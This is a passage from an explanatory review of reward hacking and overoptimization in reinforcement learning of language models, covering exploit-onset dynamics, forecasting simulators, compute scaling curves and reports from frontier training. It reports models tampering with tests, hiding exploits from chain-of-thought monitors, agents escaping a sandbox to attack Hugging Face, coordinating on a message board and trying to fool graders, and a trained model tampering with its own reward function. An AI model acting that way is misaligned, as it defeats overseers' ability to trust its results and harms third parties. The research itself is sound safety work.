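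Once every batch contains the exploit, its share of responses can grow quickly. If each step adds a constant amount to the exploit's log-odds, that share follows an S-shaped curve. At 0.23 per step, a small share doubles about every three steps. The exploit then goes from 1% of responses to 50% in 20 steps, and to 99% in another 20.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports a ramp of this kind. The company, which sells tools for reinforcement learning, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 100 steps with 128 responses per step. Part of the reward depended on whether a response contained an arbitrary word that the prompt never mentioned. In a typical run, the share of responses containing the word stayed near zero for a while, then rose to about half in roughly 20 steps. The table gives results for several words on a story-writing prompt.

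| Share of responses with the word before training | Steps until half of responses had it |
|---|---|
| 7.81% | 11 |
| 1.56% | 18 |
| 0.47% | 44 |
| 0.31% | 45 |
| 0.16% | Over 100 (48% at step 100) |

Between the first two rows, a fivefold difference in starting share added only seven steps, or about three steps per doubling. Between the last two rows, a twofold difference added more than 55 steps. A word with a 0.16% share appears in a batch of 128 only about once every five steps, so most updates cannot reinforce it. All the starting shares are whole multiples of 1 in 640, which suggests that the rarest word's share may come from a single occurrence.

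Prime Intellect concludes that rarer exploits take longer to take over, but that none is too rare to do so. The experiment supports this for exploits as rare as about 0.16% of responses, which is still 16,000 times as common as the one-in-ten-million exploit. The post also notes that the variance of the hidden reward peaks within two steps of the word reaching half of responses. This peak is a poor early warning, because the variance of any yes-or-no quantity is highest when half the cases are yes.

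An exploit can suddenly become common without much increase in KL. If an exploit goes from one in ten million responses to half of them, and the relative probabilities of the other responses stay the same, the KL from the initial policy is only 7.4 nats. With α/β = 3, the logarithmic formula would predict that gold reward is still rising at that point, since it puts the peak at 55 nats.

### How averages hide a sudden fall

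Researchers usually average gold reward over many prompts, and sometimes over several training runs. Both can turn sudden falls into a smooth curve. Suppose that in every run the gain in gold reward grows with the square root of the number of steps until the exploit takes over, and then drops to zero at once. If the wait for the exploit averages 2,400 steps, the average gain over many runs after t steps is proportional to

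√t × e^(−t/2,400)

This average peaks at 1,200 steps. In the next table, a run that has not found the exploit has a gain of 1 at that point.

| Steps | Runs still improving | Gain in those runs | Average gain over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 92% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 1,200 | 61% | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| 2,400 | 37% | 1.4 | 0.52 |
| 4,800 | 14% | 2.0 | 0.27 |
| 9,600 | 2% | 2.8 | 0.05 |

The last column looks like ordinary overoptimization even though no individual run follows it. Each run is either still improving or has already collapsed. A developer who stopped every run where the average peaks would stop 61% too early and 39% too late. Plotting the runs separately, or aligning them at their individual onsets, would show the jump. In Wolf and colleagues' repeated-training experiments, one average improved steadily from round to round even though the most overoptimized runs never recovered.

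Averaging over prompts has a similar effect within a single run, because the policy can start using an exploit at different times on different prompts. The gold reward for the 2022 sponge riddle fell and then recovered as n grew, while the average over prompts changed smoothly.

Gold reward can also fall smoothly within a single run if the policy finds many small exploits at different times. If 100 independent exploits each remove 1% of the gold reward, and the policy has found half of them on average, the total loss has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across runs. If one exploit removes all the gold reward, and half the runs have found it, the standard deviation is 50 points. Both kinds of decline could occur with the same reward model, so whether a fitted curve can predict a single run depends on how much gold reward one exploit can remove.

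Learned reward models probably have more small errors than a program that checks only whether tests pass, because they give partial credit for many features of a response. The program gives full reward to anything that gets past its check. The distinction isn't strict, since training against a learned judge in Raychev and colleagues' runs produced a policy that began nearly all of its stories with the same line.

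### Abrupt changes in controlled experiments

Pan and colleagues use the term "phase transition" for a capability threshold at which an agent's behavior changes qualitatively and true reward drops sharply. When they compared agents of different sizes, they found four abrupt drops, three in traffic control and one in setting COVID restrictions. In the COVID case, the proxy left out political cost, and the larger agent imposed strict rules before infections had visibly risen. True reward also fell in the insulin task, but not suddenly.

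In most of the tasks, proxy and true reward were strongly and positively correlated even after training, so the agents' rewards gave little warning. Pan and colleagues also tested detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent to identify harmful agents. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks. They concluded that "trend extrapolation alone is not enough to ensure the safety of ML systems."

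These transitions occurred across network sizes, so they do not show that true reward would drop suddenly during one long run. The only test of training length was the Atari one, in which true reward rose and then fell. True reward showed no such decline as network size increased, under what appears to be the same flawed reward, so a larger agent and a longer-trained one may fail in different ways.

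Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tracked a sudden change during training. They trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) on medium and hard programming problems, using 256 responses per step. A response earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also tamper with the tests, although the prompts never suggested it.

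Training went through three stages, which recurred across five random seeds for both models:

- For about 10 steps, many responses tampered with the tests, but most of these attempts failed and earned little.
- From about step 10 to step 25, tampering declined and the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with limited success.
- After about step 25, tampering returned in a form that worked, and it soon dominated.

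By the end of training, the Phi model tampered with the tests on 99.9% of held-out problems and the Llama model on 78.9%. Without access to the tests, they solved 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems. Models trained without that access solved 15.2% and 6.8%.

A forecast made at step 20 would have gotten even the direction of change wrong, because tampering attempts had been falling for ten steps and more responses were honest. The policy often tried to tamper from the start and lacked only a version that worked, so this case also differs from waiting for a one-in-ten-million event. A developer would have missed the early attempts by tracking only successful exploits, but would have thought the problem was going away by tracking all attempts.

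Wu and Tang think tampering returned because the models earned too little reward from honest solutions. When they switched to easy and medium problems, the Phi model kept solving them and never returned to tampering, though the weaker Llama model did. They also limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, lowering the limit from 50 to 10. Tighter limits shortened the honest stage and made the successful exploit appear earlier in both models. The GRPO formula above predicts this, since an exploit receives a higher normalized reward when fewer other responses succeed.

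They also suggest that honest attempts taught the models what a passing response looks like, which improved the later exploit. The result of limiting correct responses doesn't obviously support this, because the exploit came sooner when the honest stage was shorter.

Easier problems do not always delay an exploit. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, the hidden word reached half of responses after 38 steps when the stated task was nearly impossible, after 77 when it was hard but learnable, and after 47 to 51 when the policy could already do it perfectly. The two experiments probably differ because of their reward rules. Tampering gave the same test reward as an honest solution, so it had no advantage once honest solutions were common. The hidden word added reward on top of the task score, so it was the only thing left to reinforce once every response had a perfect task score.

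### Forecasting onset from smaller models

If an exploit takes over at a roughly predictable time, a developer could stop training before then without needing a gold-reward curve. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict this onset, meaning the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses are exploits. They collected 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs covered 33 training recipes, produced 19.3 million responses and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. The runs involved two known exploits: interfering with the tests and memorizing the examples shown in the prompt.

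The rate of hacking before training predicted onset poorly. Some policies that initially hacked more often took much longer to reach the threshold than policies that hacked less. For the same starting policy, onset also varied with the order of the problems, the number of responses per problem and the learning rate. It varied between repeated runs with the same settings too, so Deng and colleagues predict a distribution of onsets instead of a single training step.

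This seems to contradict the word experiment, where rarer words took longer to spread, but that experiment changed only the word and kept the policy and recipe fixed. Starting frequency can matter a lot under those conditions and still be outweighed by other differences elsewhere. In the memorization runs, ordinary faulty solutions were at first a much more common way to pass only the visible examples than clear memorization. But memorization took over, perhaps because learning it on one problem helped it spread to others.

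The simulator replaces the language model with a table of behavior shares. For each problem, it records how often responses are correct, exploit the reward or do something else. Each simulated step has three parts:

1. It draws responses for the scheduled problems according to their current shares.
2. It normalizes the rewards within each problem, as GRPO does.
3. It updates the log odds of correct and exploiting responses on every problem, including those not in the batch.

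If Δ is the total change in log odds since the start of training, the basic update is

new Δ = Δ + rate × (A × Δ + b)

The sampled responses determine A, which amplifies or dampens changes that training has already made, and b, which adds new ones. An exploit on one problem can therefore become more common on another. The full version also smooths the updates over time. Deng and colleagues fit the simulator to completed runs to learn how each problem affects the others.

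The main test used the simulator, fitted to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model with a single recipe, to predict onset in the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes. Each prediction came from 100 simulated runs. Compared with real runs, the predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets across recipes was 0.85, so the simulator was usually right about which recipes would fail first.

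| Method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator fitted to the smaller model | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the target recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The second row shows how much onset depends on chance. Five real runs of a recipe predicted onset in another five runs of that recipe less accurately than the simulator did. For one recipe, which had a lower learning rate, both methods had an error of exactly zero. Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset for any run that never reaches the threshold, so that recipe may have had no onset to predict. Excluding that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

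Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four problem orderings, which delayed onset in real training by an average of 96.6% relative to four standard orderings. Starting with easy problems made onset earlier, possibly because it left the hard problems, where honest successes are rare, until the end. Using more responses per problem also made onset earlier, as expected from both the discovery calculation and the GRPO formula.

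The onset of an exploit and the peak in gold reward can occur at different times, because the label for interfering with the tests includes some failed attempts and some correct solutions with weakened tests. An exploit can also lower gold reward long before it appears in half of all responses.

### Exploits missing from the reference runs

On an optimistic reading, *SimHack* shows that a sudden fall in gold reward can still be predicted. Ten runs of a small model were enough to learn how an exploit spreads, and the result held for a model nearly seven times as large and for training recipes not used to build the simulator. The ten runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while each run of the larger model took about 49. A developer could use small models to rank training recipes before starting a long run.

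On a more cautious reading, the researchers had already done the hardest part, because they knew what the exploits were, could label them automatically and had examples of them in the reference runs. The target runs also drew on the same set of problems. When the researchers turned from test interference to memorization, they refitted the simulator to runs that contained memorization, so there is no evidence that it can predict one exploit from another.

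The simulator also needs the target policy's starting shares. For test interference, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, or just over a million responses. An average run in their collection generated about one-seventeenth as many, so the sample should include nearly any exploit that such a run could discover at the exploit's starting rate. But the sample would have only a 10% chance of including an exploit that appears once in ten million responses. A run of 10,000 steps with 4,096 responses per step generates 41 million responses, 40 times as many as the sample.

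The results are compatible with both a gradual decline in gold reward and a drop when the policy finds an exploit. Once researchers have seen an exploit take over in a small model, they can forecast when it will take over in a somewhat larger one. They cannot yet do this for an exploit that never appeared in the small runs, perhaps because it was too rare or because the small model lacked the skill to use it.

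One possible remedy is to estimate an exploit's probability while it is too rare to sample directly. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tests this with a 20-billion-parameter open model. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on exploits, take the first words of the copy's reasoning, let the original model continue from them, and measure how often an exploit follows. They then weight each result by the original model's probability of writing those first words divided by the copy's. If the estimated probability of an exploit were far below one over the number of responses in a planned run, the run would be unlikely to discover it.

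Early in training, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated a rate of 3 in a billion, while direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. With 4,096 responses per step, the exploit would appear about once every 81,000 steps at the estimated rate, but more than once per step on average at the measured rate. Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code, which the copy's reasoning did not resemble because it turned to exploits from the start.

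The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Over the first few checkpoints, the trend perfectly separated the exploits that later became common from those that did not. But the test had 16 cases, and it was easy because it mostly distinguished a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, so the test involved no search for reward. Training the copy requires examples of exploits, and in a long run the policy might find a kind that nobody had thought to include.

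## Do compute scaling laws for reinforcement learning make long runs predictable?

Nobody can yet forecast an exploit that never appeared in smaller runs. Researchers can forecast the trained reward, the score that training maximizes, much better. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for a training recipe whose progress follows a simple curve. The resulting recipe, ScaleRL, is the strongest evidence so far that long runs can be predictable.

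### The ScaleRL curve

The curve gives the pass rate R, the share of responses with a correct final answer, after C GPU-hours of training:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before training and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its total gain. B measures efficiency, since a larger B makes the curve steeper around C_mid. With B = 1.7, the policy has made 24% of its total gain at half of C_mid, 76% at twice C_mid and 98% at ten times C_mid.

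Most experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and math problems whose answers a program could check. Every 100 steps, the researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 1,000 held-out problems. They usually ignored the first 1,500 GPU-hours when fitting the curve, because early training was less regular.

Separating the ceiling from the efficiency helps a developer choose between recipes, because the one that scores higher early can finish lower. Raising the length limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens moved the midpoint from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours, so the run with longer responses scored lower early on. But its fitted ceiling was 64.5%, compared with 61% for the shorter limit, and it eventually overtook the other run.

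### How hard the test was

In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter run and extended the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, or about 7,400 steps. They repeated the test with Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. For that run, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 45,000. In both cases, the later measurements closely followed the forecast.

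However, the forecasts covered a fairly flat part of each curve. With the published constants for the 8-billion-parameter run (A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909), the policy had 93% of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% at 100,000. Even if its pass rate had started at zero, the second half of the run would have added only 3 percentage points. Extending the curve's slope at 50,000 GPU-hours as a straight line in log C would have given a forecast less than 2 points too high. The researchers also put the margin of error for the ceiling at 2 points, based on three repeated runs. The Scout forecast was a little harder because it covered the rise from 90% to 98% of the total gain, or at most 6 points.

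The test is therefore weak evidence about the exact shape of the curve, but better evidence that training can continue for thousands of steps without collapsing. The 8-billion-parameter run had about 16 times as many steps as the runs in which Raychev and colleagues saw gold ratings peak and fall.

Other recipes did collapse. A GRPO recipe modeled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, and the study's own starting recipe after about 3,500. The researchers linked these failures to responses cut off at the length limit. Runs usually became unstable once 10 to 15% of responses were cut off, while the 8-billion-parameter ScaleRL runs stayed below 5% for most of training. Runs on Scout with another loss function, GSPO, repeatedly diverged, even after restarts from a stable checkpoint.

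Khatri and colleagues selected ScaleRL partly because it was stable. They showed that a predictable recipe exists, but a developer with a different recipe still has to find out whether it is predictable too. *How to scale RL* (2025), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes such fits as most useful for comparing design choices. It also notes that the ScaleRL study doesn't examine how the training data or the base model affects the results.

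### Other curves for the same reward

The choice of formula affects the predicted ceiling much more than the predicted next few points of pass rate. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, A − D/C^B, to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the ceiling to 74%. The sigmoid gave 64.5% for both ranges, and the actual run leveled off near 65%.

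Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, nevertheless got good results from a power law. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 math problems and measured the failure rate L, which is 1 minus the pass rate, on 500 held-out problems. For a model with N parameters, they fitted

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

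The slope k measures how quickly the failure rate falls, and it grows with model size toward a maximum:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

The researchers fitted this relationship to models with up to 32 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model. They also predicted the later part of individual runs from the early part. The same formulas fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Gains in k became much smaller above 32 billion parameters, so a developer could not assume that a frontier model would learn proportionally faster.

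Solving the equation for the pass rate gives 1 − D/C^k, which is the power law that Khatri and colleagues rejected, with its ceiling fixed at 100%. The two studies can both report good fits because they cover different parts of training. One pass over 50,000 problems in batches of 512 takes only about 100 steps, and it is hard to tell where a policy will plateau while it is still improving quickly.

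Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B on math, and in a second run on math and code, then fitted the sigmoid and a straight line in log C, which has no ceiling, to the first 200 steps. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable up to step 200, but they separated when training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

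The math run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with code leveled off as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were reliable for math benchmarks and for the average across benchmarks, but less reliable for coding and planning.

The fitted ceilings were even less dependable. The math run's fitted ceiling on MATH500, a set of competition problems, was 100%, the highest value the researchers allowed. For the run with code, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in steps. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as limits on what the policy can achieve. They derive both formulas from a simplified model in which training shifts probability toward valid reasoning strategies, but the derivation gives only approximations that hold over a limited range of compute.

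### Predictions at 10 and 100 times the compute

The longest extrapolation comes from video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind to play Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game. The agents were small networks that learned from scratch, not language models. The researchers fitted performance between 10^15 and 10^17 arithmetic operations, then tested the forecasts at 10^18 and 10^19.

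Average game score extrapolated poorly in Starpilot and did not even fit the existing data well in Craftax, because reward size does not change smoothly with learning. The researchers therefore compared every pair of agents on the same set of game levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and converted the results into Elo ratings. These ratings rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

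At 10 times the compute, the forecast was 41 points too high in Starpilot and 45 points too low in Craftax. At 100 times, it was about 80 points too high in both games, or about 11 percentage points in win rate. Part of that shortfall may be because the researchers used predicted settings for the largest runs and did not search for better ones.

In Craftax, the overall trend also hid an irregularity. A larger network scored higher than a smaller one at 10^14 operations, lower at 3 × 10^14 and higher again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think the agents first learned to fight enemies, then neglected fighting when they discovered how to enter a dungeon, which gave more reward. The smaller network could reuse its capacity for the new skill, and it got more practice for the same compute. Because such effects depend on how a game distributes its rewards, the researchers argue against expecting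 a scaling law in every environment. A language model that switches from honest solutions to an exploit could similarly break a trend.

| Study | Fitted to | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8B | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | Close match |
| Khatri and colleagues, Scout | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | Close match |
| Tan and colleagues | 0.5B to 32B models | 72B model | Slope matched closely |
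| Cheng and colleagues | 200 steps | 350 steps | Good for math, less reliable for coding and planning |
| Zheng and colleagues | 10^15 to 10^17 operations | 10^18 and 10^19 operations | Elo off by about 45 points, then 80 |

### Trained reward and gold reward

All of these curves forecast the trained reward or a closely related benchmark score, and none of the studies compares a proxy with a separate gold standard. Held-out problems show whether a policy has memorized its training problems, but not whether it has learned to fool the program that checks its answers, because the same kind of program grades the held-out answers. Wu and Tang's models, for instance, tampered with the tests on held-out problems too.

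Suppose a coding policy honestly solves 60% of its problems. Later it solves only 40% and passes the tests on another 20% by tampering with them. The pass rate is still 60%, so someone fitting a curve to it could conclude that the policy had reached its ceiling.

This problem is probably small in the math experiments, since it is hard to match an answer key without finding the right answer. For the same reason, these experiments provide only limited evidence about overoptimization. None of the three language-model studies trained against a learned reward model, where the gap between proxy and gold reward has been largest. A developer without a gold standard would usually see trained reward rise smoothly during overoptimization too.

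Fitting the ScaleRL curve to gold reward would not solve the problem, because a sigmoid that starts below its ceiling can only rise. Suppose gold reward follows the logarithmic formula of Gao and colleagues and distance d grows in proportion to compute. A sigmoid chosen to match the gain at 10%, 50% and 100% of the peak distance differs from the formula by at most 4% of the peak gain between those points, which a developer would probably consider a good fit.

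| Distance relative to peak | Actual gain / peak gain | Sigmoid forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.09 |
| 3 | −0.30 | 1.12 |

The sigmoid predicts slow improvement just as the policy starts to get worse. This is a more serious error than choosing the wrong one of the parabola and the logarithmic curve, because both predict that gold reward will fall.

The compute studies contain some evidence that performance on other tasks can stall or decline while the trained reward rises. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with smaller batches, scores on separate benchmarks stalled early, although the pass rate on held-out problems kept improving. Tan and colleagues found that training on math made their larger models worse at logic puzzles.

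Cheng and colleagues measured many such side effects after 200 steps. The table shows some results for the run trained only on math.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (math) | 75.5% | 87.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% | 22.7% |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8% | 29.1% |

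In one ToolUse example, the original model correctly made a single request for facts about axolotls. The trained model made the same request, then invented further turns of the conversation and repeated the request, so the grader marked it wrong.

The reward did not measure the skills that got worse, so these losses differ from ordinary overoptimization, in which the policy exploits an error in the checker. A developer who wanted a generally useful assistant would still count them as a loss of true quality, and could not have predicted them from the math curve. Programming improved even though the training data contained no code, so the developer could not have predicted the direction of the side effects from the trained reward either.

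### What carries over to gold-reward curves

The methods are more useful for studying overoptimization than the fitted constants are. Khatri and colleagues refitted their sigmoid to several ranges of compute and found that its ceiling stayed between 64.5% and 65.5%, whereas the power law's ceiling moved by 26 points. Researchers could refit α and β in the same way, using gold measurements they already have. If dropping the earliest measurements moves the predicted peak substantially, the forecast is not ready to use.

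Repeated runs would also help, because many of the gold-reward comparisons between policy sizes and judges rest on one run each. Khatri and colleagues ran the same recipe three times, so they could tell which differences in the ceiling were larger than chance would produce.

A stable recipe also makes it easier to tell whether a decline in gold reward comes from overoptimization. If many responses are cut off, or small numerical errors disrupt the updates, quality can fall for reasons unrelated to the reward model. Reducing such errors by computing the last layer at higher precision raised one recipe's ceiling from 52% to 61%.

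The constants themselves do not transfer. A, B and C_mid describe one combination of model, data and recipe, and none of them measures the reward's errors. They also define a curve over compute, while the gold-reward formulas use distance from the reference policy. ScaleRL has no KL penalty, so its policy may have moved very far from the reference, but GPU-hours alone do not determine how far. Placing the 7,400-step run on a gold-reward curve would require both its KL and gold scores.

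Comparing the pass rate with the fitted ceiling could still reveal some exploits. An exploit that works on problems the policy cannot solve raises the pass rate, possibly far above the forecast. A developer who saw the ScaleRL run climb from 64% to 80% would have good reason to read the responses. The comparison would miss an exploit that replaced genuine solutions, as in the tampering example above, or one that was already common when the developer fitted the curve.

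## What has been reported from frontier training?

To test the fitted curves on a frontier run, a developer would have to publish gold reward at several checkpoints, with the KL or number of steps at each, for a reward that stayed the same throughout. No full curve of this kind is known to have been published. The evidence below comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers who worked with them, so it does not cover any measurements by Google DeepMind or the open-weight laboratories. It shows that large policies find exploits but provides little information about the shape of the curve.

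Most reports from frontier training concern different errors from those in the 2022 experiment. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts exploits by what the policy takes advantage of. These targets range from surface features that a learned reward model happens to score highly to tests and logs that a policy with tools can tamper with. The 2022 policies had no tools and could exploit only the reward model. Frontier developers mostly describe exploits in coding and computer tasks, where a program usually supplies at least part of the reward.

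### Exploit rates within a run

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For its technical report on the incident, OpenAI also examined how it had trained the models. It searched millions of responses for misbehavior, partly by reviewing the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Cheating increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, the policy also probed systems outside its task more often as training continued, and sometimes earned reward for it.

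Gold reward can rise even as the exploit rate rises. Suppose exploits grow from 1% to 5% of responses, while the success rate on the remaining responses rises from 50% to 60%. Honest solutions then increase from 49.5% to 57% of all responses. OpenAI's account of training gives rates of misbehavior but not of honest success, and it plots the probing rate only for "some part of training".

The trend also depends on what is measured. In the same run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. After incidents in which its own models misread evidence in ways that favored continuing their task, Anthropic examined this kind of biased reasoning and found that its rate did not grow over reinforcement learning.

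These measurements become less reliable if a policy learns to hide its exploits. Deng and colleagues cite OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) for the risk that training against a monitor teaches a policy to do this. A falling exploit rate could then mean fewer exploits or better hidden ones. Developers can also create this problem by accident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a fraction of the company's runs had unintentionally trained on chain of thought, which it tries to avoid for this reason. OpenAI's models still described their attempts to deceive the automated graders very openly in their reasoning, so concealment was probably not a large source of error in OpenAI's measurements.

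### Sensitivity to the grader

The closest thing to a published curve by checkpoint measures how much a policy cares about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. The researchers then compared how often each copy used the style:

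grader gap = rate when the grader favors the style − rate when the other authority favors it

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A policy unaffected by either preference would have a gap near zero, and one that followed the other authority's preference would have a negative gap.

The gap trended upward from the early to the late checkpoints. It stayed small and comparatively flat when the documents put two other authorities in conflict, so the policy had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The late checkpoint's behavior on two honesty tests also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, the researchers measured two open models that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained to exploit rewards. This training raised the gap for gpt-oss-120b from 33 to 86 points on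 one coding style. Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned to exploit rewards less thoroughly.

A policy that optimizes for a high score will still do honest work whenever the grader can distinguish it from dishonest work, so a larger grader gap doesn't necessarily mean lower gold reward. The result matters more for adversarial Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to show. A policy that reasons about its grader might search for grader errors that training has never rewarded. In that case, the earlier waiting-time calculation would predict the onset of exploitation too late, because it assumes that the policy finds a rare exploit by chance.

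Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that a monitor of the model's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. A single rate can't show a trend, and a policy can be aware of a grader without exploiting it.

### Rewards that change during training

The scaling formulas describe a fixed proxy, but frontier developers repair the reward during training. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of exploits. For example, the policy kept raising a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding more and more disclaimers and caveats. This looks much like ordinary overoptimization, since some caveats do make an answer more honest. Anthropic changed the environments (the tasks and the programs or judges that score them)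 and resumed from a checkpoint from before the behavior began.

Rollbacks remove the most informative part of the curve. If developers roll back whenever they notice a decline, the surviving records of frontier runs will show many rises and few declines, even if every run would eventually have peaked. A repair also changes α and β, as a new reward model does, so a single curve fitted to gold measurements from before and after the repair could be badly wrong.

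Anthropic noticed only late in training that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to exploit rewards. By spring 2026, it was building environments faster than it could vet them, and exploits and misconfigurations had begun to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of these environments for problems including exploits, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers had also dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

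The 10% figure is a share of environments, and we can't convert it into a loss of gold reward because a flawed environment might produce an exploit in nearly every response or in almost none. The small experiments typically use one proxy or one flawed checker, whereas a frontier run draws on a large and changing collection of environments. If the share of flawed environments stays the same, doubling the collection doubles the number of flaws the policy could find, and neither formula has a term for that.

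### A large model trained on exploitable tasks

Anthropic has also tested training without these repairs. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable. Each had either led to exploits in a real training run or failed a quality review. The model learned to exploit its rewards. In simulations, it also attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key and tampered with its own reward function. The starting checkpoint never made unauthorized attacks.

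This is the clearest evidence that optimizing flawed rewards can make a very large policy worse, because it compares the same model before and after training. But two points can't locate a peak. The researchers also chose the environments because they were flawed. They consider the result a plausible picture of a real run without serious efforts to prevent exploits. It doesn't forecast the outcome of a run with such efforts.

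*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Anthropic study, also examined production training. Deng and colleagues cite it, along with smaller experiments, as evidence that reinforcement learning can find an exploit that is rare at first and quickly make it common. This evidence supports the possibility that gold reward could fall suddenly, but it doesn't help a developer choose between the logarithmic formula and the parabola.

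The 2026 experiment raises another difficulty in measuring gold reward at the frontier. The trained model appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader or without a harmful way to earn a high score, so a developer who used such tests as the gold standard would have recorded little or no decline. Separate tests of quality are open to this problem. The 2022 experiment avoided it because the gold reward model scored the same responses as the proxy, so the policy could not behave differently for each.

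### Optimizing a scorer without further training

The Hugging Face incident bears on the scaling laws because the agents put enormous effort into raising a score, although nobody was updating the models' weights at the time. The evaluation, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 198 of them had never been solved by any model. Many of the agents came across an improvised message board and exchanged ideas there. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from the unsolved set, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This fits the controlled experiments, in which exploits spread most easily when honest solutions earned little reward.

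Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents worked out within hours how to produce correct answers by an unintended route. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they devoted much of their effort to fooling that check, which, as far as METR knows, did not exist. The attack on Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the scorer worked rather than at stealing answers.

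Both scaling formulas relate gold reward to a proxy that the policy is actually optimizing, but here the agents were optimizing against a scorer they had imagined. This effort raises neither proxy nor gold reward, so even perfect knowledge of the real scorer would not have let anyone predict it.

The distance d has a similar limitation, because the same weights can behave very differently in different setups. Agents were more likely to join the message board when OpenAI gave them more room to reason. Their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary tests with the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. A gold-reward curve measured with one prompt and a short reasoning limit might therefore be of little use for another setup.

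### Comparisons between released models

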